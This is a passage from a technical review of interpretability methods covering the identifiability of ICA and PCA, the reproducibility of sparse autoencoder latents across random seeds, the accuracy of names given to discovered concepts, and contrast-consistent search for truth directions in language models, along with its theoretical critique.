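| DMA | 0.369 | 0.392 | 0.435 |

As the theory predicts, ICA was by far the best method when the properties were independent, and its score halved when the colours of the floor and the background became strongly correlated. DMA then did best, but its score of about 0.4 is still poor. This may be partly because the network does not represent every property as a direction.

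Leemann and colleagues also tested four networks that encode and rebuild pictures, each with three pairs of correlated properties. In all twelve cases, PCA's directions matched the properties less well than the network's individual activations did. PCA would return those same directions on every run, so perfect repeatability is no evidence that a method has found the right concepts.

### Training the same sparse autoencoder twice

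The theorems for PCA and ICA assume there are as many properties as activations. Sparse autoencoders usually have many more latents than activations, so the theorems do not cover them. Researchers have instead trained sparse autoencoders several times to test whether they find the same latents each time.

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with different seeds on the smallest version of GPT-2. Standard SAEs, which use ReLU and a sparsity penalty, learned similar directions each time, an encouraging early result. SAEs trained to preserve the model's output instead of its activations learned quite different directions with each seed. The directions were similar again when the SAEs also had to preserve the activations of later layers. Evidently, many different dictionaries can preserve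 the output if that is the only requirement.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement. They trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both SAEs received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so they differed only in their starting weights.

Comparing the two SAEs is awkward because latents have no fixed order, so the fifth latent in one may correspond to the 20,000th in the other. To match them, Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. Here are made-up similarities for two latents from each SAE.

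| | Latent B1 | Latent B2 |
|---|---|---|
| Latent A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Latent A2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Pairing A1 with B1, its closest match, would leave A2 with B2 and give an average of 0.50. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for an average of 0.825.

Paulo and Belrose ran the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder's weights and once on the decoder's directions. They counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. The two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger language model, the figure was 30 per cent. A similarity of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, so even a shared latent can differ noticeably from its partner. But most pairs were either clearly similar or clearly dissimilar, and choosing each latent's closest match instead of using the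 Hungarian algorithm made almost no difference.

Unlike the mismatched CAVs from ADE20k and Pascal, these SAEs came from identical data.

The share of latents without a counterpart fell only slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents seemed meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could use that description to predict fairly well where the latent was active. The latent it was paired with in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of just 0.10 and responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. A single run therefore misses patterns that another run would find and that people could understand.

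Two SAEs also had less in common when they had more latents or more active latents per input, and more in common after longer training. On GPT-2, SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty had more in common with each other than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. This probably explains much of the contrast with Braun and colleagues' result. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the many local optima of the training loss, which are solutions that no small change can improve. They conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

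### Which latents return

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined which latents return and whether the others matter. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, using the same billion tokens in the same order. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active for each token. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They called a latent stable if it had a match in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs (91 or more) and unstable if it had a match in at most 5 per cent (4 or fewer).

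About 52 per cent of latents were stable and 10 per cent were unstable. On average, a latent had a match in 75 per cent of the other runs. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42 per cent, but Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model and half as many latents, and they compared only the decoder's directions. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) restricts the size of an SAE's weights to try to improve agreement. Because the choice of measure matters, it uses both a count based on the decoder and a stricter one that also requires the encoder to agree.

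To test whether unstable latents matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set some latents to zero, rebuilt the activations and ran the rest of GPT-2 on them. Because unstable latents were active on only 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones, they removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the stable latents still damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions far more. This is good evidence that stable latents carry most of the information the model uses.

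Unstable latents are also more likely than stable ones to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. In descriptions written by a language model, "substring" appeared for 39 per cent of unstable latents and 11 per cent of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared for 4 and 32 per cent respectively.

Gerasimov and colleagues do not think unstable latents are just noise. Suppose several related concepts have directions in the same plane. Any two non-parallel directions in it are enough to rebuild every vector in the plane, so one SAE may learn one pair and another SAE a different pair. None of the directions match, but both SAEs have found the same plane. This is the earlier argument about R, applied to a small part of the dictionary.

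In the GPT-2 experiment, the main dimensions of the unstable directions in one SAE also accounted well for the unstable directions in the others. This evidence is somewhat weak because the unstable directions effectively filled 59 to 65 per cent of the available dimensions (the stable ones filled about 80 per cent), and a subspace that large would capture much of any set of directions.

Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations, each 32 numbers long, from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 directions almost perfectly with every seed, but the latents they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Shared planes can therefore cause instability by themselves, though the researchers acknowledge that this does not prove they cause all the instability in real models.

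The results for different kinds of SAE show a trade-off between stability and reconstruction. HierarchicalTopK in the table is a version of TopK trained to work with different numbers of active latents.

| Type of SAE | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
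| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

ReLU with a penalty was the most stable and rebuilt the activations least accurately. TopK with 64 active latents was the least stable and rebuilt them most accurately. More training reduced the instability, but about 8 per cent of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

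Latents may be much less stable when a very large number are active at once. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, after a billion tokens, about 64 per cent of latents were stable with 64 active at a time and 56 per cent with 128, but almost none with 256. Six statistics from a single training run predicted stability with an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 for activation frequency and 0.5 for guessing. Someone who can train only one SAE could use such statistics to mark the latents that deserve less trust.

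Researchers with enough compute to train several SAEs can combine them to produce a more stable one. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the directions from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and used the most reproducible ones to initialize a new SAE. After brief training, the new SAE had few unstable latents and explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one.

### Building directions from real activations

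Another remedy changes what the SAE is allowed to learn. The decoder of an ordinary SAE can point in any direction, including directions in which the network never produces activations. *Archetypal SAE* requires every direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors:

D = WA

Here A contains the activation vectors, and each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to 1. With the activations (2, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 3), every permitted vector lies inside the triangle with those corners. This constraint greatly limits which dictionaries an SAE can learn, so different runs should give more similar ones.

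The constraint could also exclude the right answer. If the true directions for stripes and grass are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and every picture contains some of both, then no average of these three vectors points along either direction, so none can represent stripes alone.

In practice, there are far too many activation vectors to average, so the paper first uses K-means to replace them with 32,000 representative points. Because these points miss some of the extremes, a relaxed version adds a small correction to each direction. Researchers therefore have to run an extra clustering step and choose an extra setting, the maximum length of the correction.

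The paper measured stability as the average cosine similarity of matched directions across four runs. These are the results for the image model DINOv2, with 2,000 directions. Semi-NMF and convex NMF are variants of NMF that accept negative activations.

| Method | Variance explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| SAE with a sparsity penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.93 |
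| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 |

The relaxed archetypal SAE was as stable as the older factorisation methods and rebuilt the activations almost as well as TopK. But some of its stability may come from its initialisation. In the published pseudocode, each direction starts at one of the K-means points rather than at a random position, so if all four runs used the same points, they also started with the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that all started from the same seed. They suspect that the shared seed helped another team match latents between neighbouring layers in that collection. Repeating the archetypal experiment with new K-means points for each run would show how much the starting point matters.

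The paper also tested whether the directions were correct, using collages of four objects from a known set. It measured how accurately a single latent could signal whether each object was present. On DINOv2, accuracy was 94 per cent for the relaxed archetypal SAE and 81 per cent for TopK. The sets contained between 9 and 20 objects, so if all objects were equally common, always answering "absent" would be right 56 to 80 per cent of the time. Against that baseline, TopK did rather badly and the archetypal SAE did well. However, every SAE in this test had as many latents as there were objects, and nobody knows the right number for a real network.

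### Errors that return on every run

A latent that returns with every seed may still be misleading, because the training objective can favor the same mistake each time. One possible example is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces a general latent with several more specific ones. Braun and colleagues point out that a large enough dictionary could give every input its own direction. Two large SAEs trained on the same network could therefore yield matching concepts that differ from those found by two small SAEs.

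Feature absorption is harder to notice. Paulo and Belrose describe an example from Chanin and colleagues (2024), in which an SAE has a general latent for words that start with "L" and a specific one for the word "lion". The general latent may fail to respond to "lion".

The sparsity penalty can explain why. Suppose that "starts with L" has the direction (1, 0), "lion" has the direction (0, 1), and the word "lion" produces the activations (1, 1). If each direction has its own latent, both latents have a weight of 1 and the total penalty is 2λ. If the lion latent instead learns the direction (1, 1), scaled to a length of 1, it can reconstruct the activations alone with a weight of about 1.41. The penalty falls to about 1.41λ and the reconstruction is still perfect. The "starts with L" latent then activates on "lemon" and "lamp" but not on "lion". The penalty favors this error whatever the seed.

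Some of Paulo and Belrose's results suggest that absorption and agreement between runs can increase together. Their SAEs agreed more when fewer latents were active and when training lasted longer. According to a benchmark they cite, both changes also make absorption more common. They found no absorption in their own SAEs, but they caution that the available test may not suit the layers they studied.

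Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of a few "atomic" directions from a very large set, and that the inputs contain enough different combinations of these directions. Under these assumptions, they prove that any other dictionary that describes every vector exactly must either use more directions per input or contain more directions in total. A smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many directions for some inputs. Sparsity is then enough to rule out the mixed dictionaries that R can produce. They also prove that, under further conditions, an SAE that is too small for all the atomic directions will still recover the most common ones.

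Peng and colleagues tested this theory on two models that turn texts into vectors, using SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents. About 70 per cent of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions, while the figure for PCA was usually about 1 per cent and never more than 15. These experiments varied SAE size and training data but did not isolate the effect of the seed, so they do not contradict Paulo and Belrose. Peng and colleagues also found that common latents were more likely to persist, which fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that stable latents are active more often.

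The theory also predicts that a general latent lost through splitting should return in a large enough dictionary. The best latent for detecting words starting with "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew, then improved again at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents as the largest ones, so splitting may result from allowing too few active latents. But in the studies of random seeds, TopK SAEs agreed less when they were allowed more active latents, so reducing splitting this way could make the results less repeatable.

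### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A more basic check is to apply the method to an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described what each latent responded to, then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in new texts had activated the latent. If SAEs mainly reveal what a network has learned, these judgements should be much more accurate for the trained models.

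In many cases, the random and trained models had similar scores. Scores fell to about the level of guessing only in a control condition where a word entered the model as a different random vector each time it occurred. The random models probably scored well because their latents responded to something real but simple. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, and a latent that responds only to that word is easy to describe. Despite the similar scores, Heap and colleagues found that latents in the random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer, while those in the trained models responded to a wider range in later layers.

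Heap and colleagues stress that SAEs may still find learned features in trained models, and they cite two earlier studies with different results from theirs. In one, description scores distinguished trained models from random ones, but the models had only one layer. In the other, SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models of chess games than in random ones. Heap and colleagues also found a clearer gap between trained and random models for small models than for large ones.

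Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-2 and also measured stability. The latents of a random GPT-2 could again receive high description scores, but very few of them reappeared when the SAE was trained with other seeds, whereas a large share of the trained model's latents did. Training SAEs with several seeds can therefore reveal a failure that can't be detected from description scores alone. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely include a random copy of the network as a baseline, which would also show how much stability to expect from a network that has learned nothing.

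## How do discovered concepts get their names, and are the names right?

A sparse autoencoder learns a direction for each latent and computes how strongly the latent activates on each input, but it doesn't name the latent. A name such as "striped" or "legal language" is a later guess about what the inputs that activate the latent most have in common. The guess can be wrong even if the latent is useful.

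### Three ways to choose a name

The simplest way to name a concept is for a person to look at its strongest examples and describe what they share. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of a latent that responds to "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", which suggests mathematics, and one that responds to "freind", "adress" and "recieve", which suggests spelling mistakes. But SAEs typically have 16,384 to 262,144 latents, and researchers usually inspect only about a hundred by hand. People may also choose different words for the same examples, as they did in ACE's naming test.

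A second way uses a vision-language model such as CLIP, which turns both pictures and text into vectors. CLIP learned from pictures with captions, and its training gave each picture a vector similar to its caption's. This makes it possible to compare any picture with any word. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, used CLIP to name the neurons of other image networks. CLIP first scores every picture in a collection against every word in a vocabulary. The network under study then processes the same pictures, and software records how strongly a neuron responds to each one. The name is the word that best fits the pictures with the strongest responses:

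score of a word = log P(word fits this neuron's top pictures) − λ log P(word fits a typical neuron's top pictures)

The second term penalises words such as "photograph", which would fit almost any neuron, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, trained an SAE on CLIP's picture vectors. The latents' directions are in the same space as CLIP's text vectors, so each latent can be named after the word with the highest cosine similarity to its direction, out of 20,000 common English words. For example, if a direction is (0.6, 0.8), the vector for "red" is (0.8, 0.6) and the vector for "round" is (1, 0), the similarities are 0.96 and 0.6, so the name is "red". Every latent gets a name this way, even if no word is close to its direction. In a user study, latents whose directions were far from any word were less likely to have a consistent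 meaning.

To name a latent in a language model, researchers usually have another language model read texts that activate it and write a description. A model then uses the description to try to predict the latent's activity on other texts. In a simulation test, it predicts how strongly the latent activates on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. In a detection test, it picks out the texts that activate the latent. In a fuzzing test, some tokens are marked, and it judges whether they fit the description.

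### Why the strongest examples can mislead

Suppose a latent is active on 90 of 100 pictures of red objects and on 300 of 10,000 other pictures. If we treat it as a detector for red, its recall is the share of red pictures that activate it, and its precision is the share of activating pictures that are red:

recall = 90 / 100 = 90%

precision = 90 / (90 + 300) ≈ 23%

The latent rarely misses a red object, but more than three quarters of the pictures that activate it are not red.

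A gallery of the strongest examples might not show this at all. If the latent's strength is between 6 and 10 on the red objects and between 1 and 5 on the other pictures, the top 20 pictures are all red. Twenty pictures drawn at random from the 390 would include only about five red ones. If we counted only strengths above 5, precision would rise to 100 per cent and recall would stay the same. "Red" is therefore a good name only for the latent's strong responses, but the weak ones also contribute to the rebuilt activations.

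A test with equal numbers of red and other pictures would also make the name look good. The latent is right for 90 per cent of the red pictures and 97 per cent of the others, an average of 93.5 per cent. Its precision is low on the full collection because red pictures are rare there, but they make up half of the balanced test.

A gallery can also fail to show that a name is too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) describes a hypothetical neuron that responds only to pets and is tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

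| Name | Activating pictures that fit the name | Pictures fitting the name that activate the neuron | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The gallery shows only pictures that activate the neuron, and "animal" fits them as well as "pet" does. The overlap, which is the measure Network Dissection uses, separates all three names. For the red latent it would be 90 / 400, or about 0.23. (Oikarinen and colleagues call the first column recall and the second precision, the reverse of the red example, because they ask how well the name predicts the neuron's activity.)

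They then tested 18 measures for scoring names. They took correct labels and either removed half at random, to imitate a name that is too narrow, or added as many wrong labels as there were correct ones, to imitate a name that is too broad. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, overlap, F1 (which combines precision and recall) and AUPRC (which summarises precision across all levels of recall). Most of the others failed because they handle rare concepts badly, a serious weakness for SAEs, whose latents are rarely active.

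The choice of test inputs matters as much as the formula. Correlation passed on a random sample of inputs but failed when half the inputs were a neuron's strongest examples, a common way to save work. Oikarinen and colleagues measured how reliably each score ranked correct names above wrong ones for neurons whose correct names were known, on a scale from about 0 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking. Correlation scored 0.88 on ordinary samples and 0.66 when more of the neuron's strongest examples were included.

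Some recent work still relies on the texts that activate a latent most. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o reads these texts and returns both a description and an interpretability score. The paper checks these judgements against human annotators, but people who see only the top-activating texts can miss the same errors.

### Different texts suggest different names

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that the name can depend on which texts a person inspects. They looked at the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. Each set of texts suggested a clear but different name. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with dates. In novels, they described people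 taking things out of pockets and cases.

Annotators looked at the top ten sentences from four collections of text for 25 neurons and 33 random directions. Both annotators saw a pattern in only 14 per cent of randomly chosen sets of sentences, but they saw one for 80 per cent of the neurons and 82 per cent of the random directions. A clear pattern among the top examples is therefore poor evidence that a direction is special. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

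Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ten furthest along almost any direction are likely to resemble each other. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the top ten come from a different cluster in each one.

Some directions had a more general meaning. For 1.9 per cent of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more or less common in all four collections as the neuron's activation increased. Chance would produce such a trend in a single collection 1.7 per cent of the time, and almost never in all four. The study examined neurons and random directions, not SAE latents, which may be more consistent. But its lesson about galleries applies to any direction, because a ranking depends on which inputs are ranked.

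### How accurate are automatic descriptions?

*SAEExplainer* (2026) describes two plausible names that were wrong. A published description linked one latent to instructions for web development, but texts written to match it did not activate the latent at all. The latent responded to code in Dart, a programming language. Another latent was described as "third-person singular verbs" but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. These cases were chosen to show the advantages of the paper's own method, so they can't be used to estimate how common such mistakes are.

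*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) informally checked how accurately latents were described. The researchers asked language models to turn the descriptions into search patterns, then compared the matches with the latents' activity. About half of the latents checked had nearly perfect descriptions, with an F1 of at least 99.5 per cent. The other descriptions were too broad, to varying degrees. This method suits latents that respond to particular strings of text better than those that respond to a topic or tone.

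Different tests catch different errors in a name. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) points out that a name that is too broad scores badly when a model writes new texts from it, because many of those texts won't activate the latent. A name that is too narrow scores badly when the model has to recognise texts known to activate the latent. *FADE* (2025) therefore combines four measures, including one that tests the latent's effect on the output of the model being studied, and finds that relying on a single measure often gives incomplete or misleading descriptions.

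High scores may also reflect the way a test is built. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 latents on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores descriptions and their scores. The activating examples were 17 tokens long and usually had the strongest activation in the middle. A rule that ignored the description and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions.

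Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the software. With randomly placed marks on the inactive examples instead, the rule scored 0.880 and no longer beat the language models on significantly more tests. In the few cases where the rule was wrong, the models rarely agreed with it. A score of 0.838 on these tests is not good evidence that the models used the descriptions, though they may well have.

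Chen also cut ordinary text at random points, which removed the clue about position. In a simulation test with 49 latents, one scoring model's predictions correlated at 0.331 with the true strengths when it was given the right descriptions, and at 0.013 when the descriptions were shuffled among latents. So the descriptions carry information, but a correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about 11 per cent of the variation in strength. Some of the shortfall may come from the scoring model.

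### Dependence on the vocabulary, the corpus and the describing model

Concepts can be discovered without labelled examples to define them, but naming them brings back some dependence on such examples. Oikarinen and Weng tested names on the last layer of an ImageNet classifier, where the correct name for each neuron is the class it represents. They used a separate text model to compare the meanings of the chosen and correct names by cosine similarity.

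| Pictures | Vocabulary | Similarity to the correct name |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 3,000 words | 0.42 |
| ImageNet | 20,000 words | 0.53 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet's class names | 0.97 |
| Broden | 20,000 words | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures of 100 kinds of object) | 20,000 words | 0.37 |

The near-perfect score came from a vocabulary that contained little besides the right answers. Nobody has such a list for hidden neurons. Oikarinen and Weng judged the names of 500 randomly chosen neurons and found that 65.5 per cent were a good match.

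CLIP-Dissect depends less on its probe pictures than Network Dissection, which can only assign labels that occur in its probe dataset. Using CIFAR-100, which contains no dogs, CLIP-Dissect named the correct breed for 46 of 118 neurons that detect dog breeds. This works because CLIP has already learned from captions which pictures match which words. The user no longer has to label pictures, but the method still depends on captions written by people.

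For language models, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compared how several choices affect description scores. Their statistic measures how much of the variation in scores comes from stable differences between latents. A value near 1 means that latents keep their scores when the choice changes, and they count anything below 0.5 as poor. These are the results for Pythia 160M.

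| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Random sample from the same collection | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

The describing model mattered, but the choice of texts usually mattered more. Some differences between collections are legitimate, because a latent for computer code may have little to respond to in Wikipedia. But that doesn't explain differences between two random samples from the same collection. With simulation or detection, the ten highest-scoring latents in one sample did not reliably overlap with the top ten in another.

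Average scores hide this problem, because the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across all four collections while the scores of individual latents changed a lot. The type of SAE affected scores less than these choices combined, so a small difference between two papers' scores is weak evidence that one SAE is better. The descriptions remained similar throughout according to automatic measures of meaning, which suggests that the scores are less stable than the names. Van der Ben and colleagues tested only the reliability of the scores, not their validity.

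### Testing and revising a name

The main reply to these problems is that an SAE latent's name is separate from its direction. A poor name doesn't change the latent's direction or activity, so a researcher can test the name on new data and replace it without retraining the SAE. In TCAV, by contrast, poor examples change the CAV and every score computed from it.

Rao and colleagues show how easily a latent's name can change with the vocabulary. Their method named two latents "bridge", although they responded to different kinds of bridge. When they added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary, each latent got the more precise name. When they removed "bridge" instead, the names became "Prague" and "Lisbon", cities with a prominent arch bridge and a prominent suspension bridge, respectively. The latents were the same in all three cases, but a user who saw only the last pair of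 names would have thought the network recognised cities.

A good test of a name uses different data from the data that suggested it. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two language models, Qwen and Mistral, each wrote descriptions from one set of articles and tested the other's descriptions on a separate set. The examples covered the full range of a latent's activation strengths, which guards against the problem in the red example. Some tests also included texts where the latent was inactive but a similar latent was active, so that overly broad descriptions would score poorly. *Glyph* (2026) also tests names for patterns in clinical data on held-out samples. In *SAGE* (2025), a language model proposes several descriptions, tests them against the SAE and refines them over several rounds.

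Held-out data can have the same gaps as the original data. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* gives the example of a latent that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" never appears without "Hello" in the dataset, the description will probably be just "Tom", and it will get a perfect score on held-out texts too. To find the error, someone has to test a sentence such as "I met Tom", which they can write themselves or take from a different dataset. Two language models can also share a bias, so agreement between them is only moderate evidence that a description is right.

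*DECODE* distinguishes errors in a description from failures in the direction itself, which a new name cannot fix. If a description misses a spelling pattern or topic that the inputs share, rewriting it can help. But if a latent responds to unrelated inputs, or two latents divide one concept arbitrarily, the problem is in the SAE.

An SAE may also lack a latent for the concept. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) describes activations without an SAE. A language model searches a database of 26 million stored activation vectors and the texts that produced them. The method at first did badly on summaries of bills from the US Congress because the database contained few legal documents. Adding a small set of legal documents solved the problem without any training. Balasubramanian and Feizi argue that if an SAE's training texts leave out a subject, the only remedy is to retrain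 the SAE.

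## Can a language model's knowledge be found without truth labels?

A language model's knowledge can, to some extent, be found without truth labels. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) often separates true answers from false ones this way, but many features besides truth also satisfy its training objective, and a small change to the prompts can make it find one of those instead.

### How CCS works

Burns and colleagues make contrast pairs from questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and "Is 22 + 59 = 237?" by adding "Yes" to one copy of each question and "No" to the other. They run both copies through the language model and record the activations at the last token.

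The most obvious difference between the halves is the final word. To remove this difference, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" halves from each "Yes" half, then do the same for the "No" halves. Suppose a layer has only two activations. The first is 5 after "Yes" and 1 after "No", and the second is 2 for a true answer and 0 for a false one. If half the answers in each group are true, the averages are (5, 1) for "Yes" and (1, 1) for "No".

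| Question and answer | Activations | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | (5, 2) | (0, 1) |
| Are cats mammals? No | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? Yes | (5, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? No | (1, 2) | (0, 1) |

Only the difference between true and false remains.

CCS then trains a linear probe on these normalised activations. A sigmoid function squeezes the probe's weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1, which should represent the probability that the answer is true. If p⁺ is this number for the "Yes" half and p⁻ is the number for the "No" half, training minimises the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

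consistency loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency loss is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A useless probe that gives 0.5 to everything would satisfy this loss, so the confidence loss requires one of the two probabilities to be close to 0. The consistency loss is still needed because a probe that gives 0 to everything would satisfy the confidence loss.

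Suppose p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2. The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04. Both p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ estimate the probability that the answer is "yes", so CCS averages them and predicts (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85.

If the probe had given 0.2 to the "Yes" half and 0.9 to the "No" half, both losses would be the same. A probe for falsehood therefore fits as well as a probe for truth, so Burns and colleagues used the correct answers to determine which side meant true. They also propose a way to do this without labels, using two statements that the probe puts on opposite sides, so that one should be true and the other false. Joining them with "and" gives a false statement, and joining them with "or" gives a true one, so the side where the probe puts the "and" statement must be the false side. This works only if the model can evaluate combined statements and the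 probe has found truth.

### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics, reading comprehension and common-sense questions. They averaged the results over five language models, leaving out a sixth, T0, because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

Burns and colleagues compared CCS with the models' own zero-shot answers, which are the answers a model gives the higher probability when it is shown no examples. Models often give one answer a higher probability regardless of the question, so the researchers calibrated these answers by moving the threshold until half of the predictions fell on each side.

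| Method | Truth labels in training | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated zero-shot answers | No | 67.2% | 6.1 |
| PCA on contrast pairs | No | 70.1% | 4.1 |
| CCS | No | 71.2% | 3.2 |
| Labelled linear probe | Yes | 83.7% | 2.4 |

CCS was more accurate than the models' own zero-shot answers and depended less on the wording of the prompt. But the labelled probe was 12.5 points more accurate than CCS, so the activations contained much more information about the right answers than CCS extracted. The results also varied between models. For T5, CCS was right 71.5 per cent of the time, compared with 58.8 per cent for the zero-shot answers, while for RoBERTa it was about two points less accurate than the zero-shot answers.

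A probe that had learned a peculiarity of one dataset should fail on others. Burns and colleagues found that CCS usually transferred well, even between tasks with different answer words. Probes trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8 per cent accuracy on other datasets. This is good evidence that CCS was finding a general feature, although it does not show that the feature was truth.

CCS is mainly meant to find what a model knows even when its output is false. To test this, Burns and colleagues began their prompts with questions with absurd answers, including one that placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon, hoping that the models would imitate the errors. Most models were barely affected, but UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent.

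This result is weaker than it looks. Correct answers at the start of the prompt had much the same effect as absurd ones, so the unusual format may have lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy more than the falsehoods did. CCS was robust only when it used activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, the part that reads the input. With activations from the decoder, which produces the output, accuracy fell from 81.0 to 73.5 per cent. In another model, DeBERTa, the misleading text reduced CCS's accuracy by about three points and zero-shot accuracy by less than one.

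### Any yes-no feature can satisfy the losses

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the losses alone give no reason to expect the feature found to be truth. Burns and colleagues had expected few features other than truth to be consistent across negations.

Let h be any yes-no feature of the questions, for example whether a question has an even number of letters. Set h to 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and consider a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Its losses are

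consistency loss = (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0

confidence loss = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The confidence loss is 0 because one of h and 1 − h is always 0. The probe's prediction is (h + 1 − (1 − h)) / 2 = h. A probe that only detects whether the number of letters is even therefore achieves the lowest possible loss.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove a version for probes that are less than certain. Take the pair with p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 and replace each number with 1 minus itself, which gives 0.1 and 0.8. The prediction changes from 0.85 to 0.15, but the consistency loss is still 0.01. The confidence loss falls from 0.04 to 0.01, because the original formula gives a lower loss when either number is close to 0 but not when either is close to 1. They see no reason for this asymmetry and replace the formula with the square of the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. The confidence loss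 is then 0.01 in both cases. The same replacement of p⁺ and p⁻ can be made for any selection of questions, so for every possible list of answers, some probe gives those answers with the same loss as the original probe.

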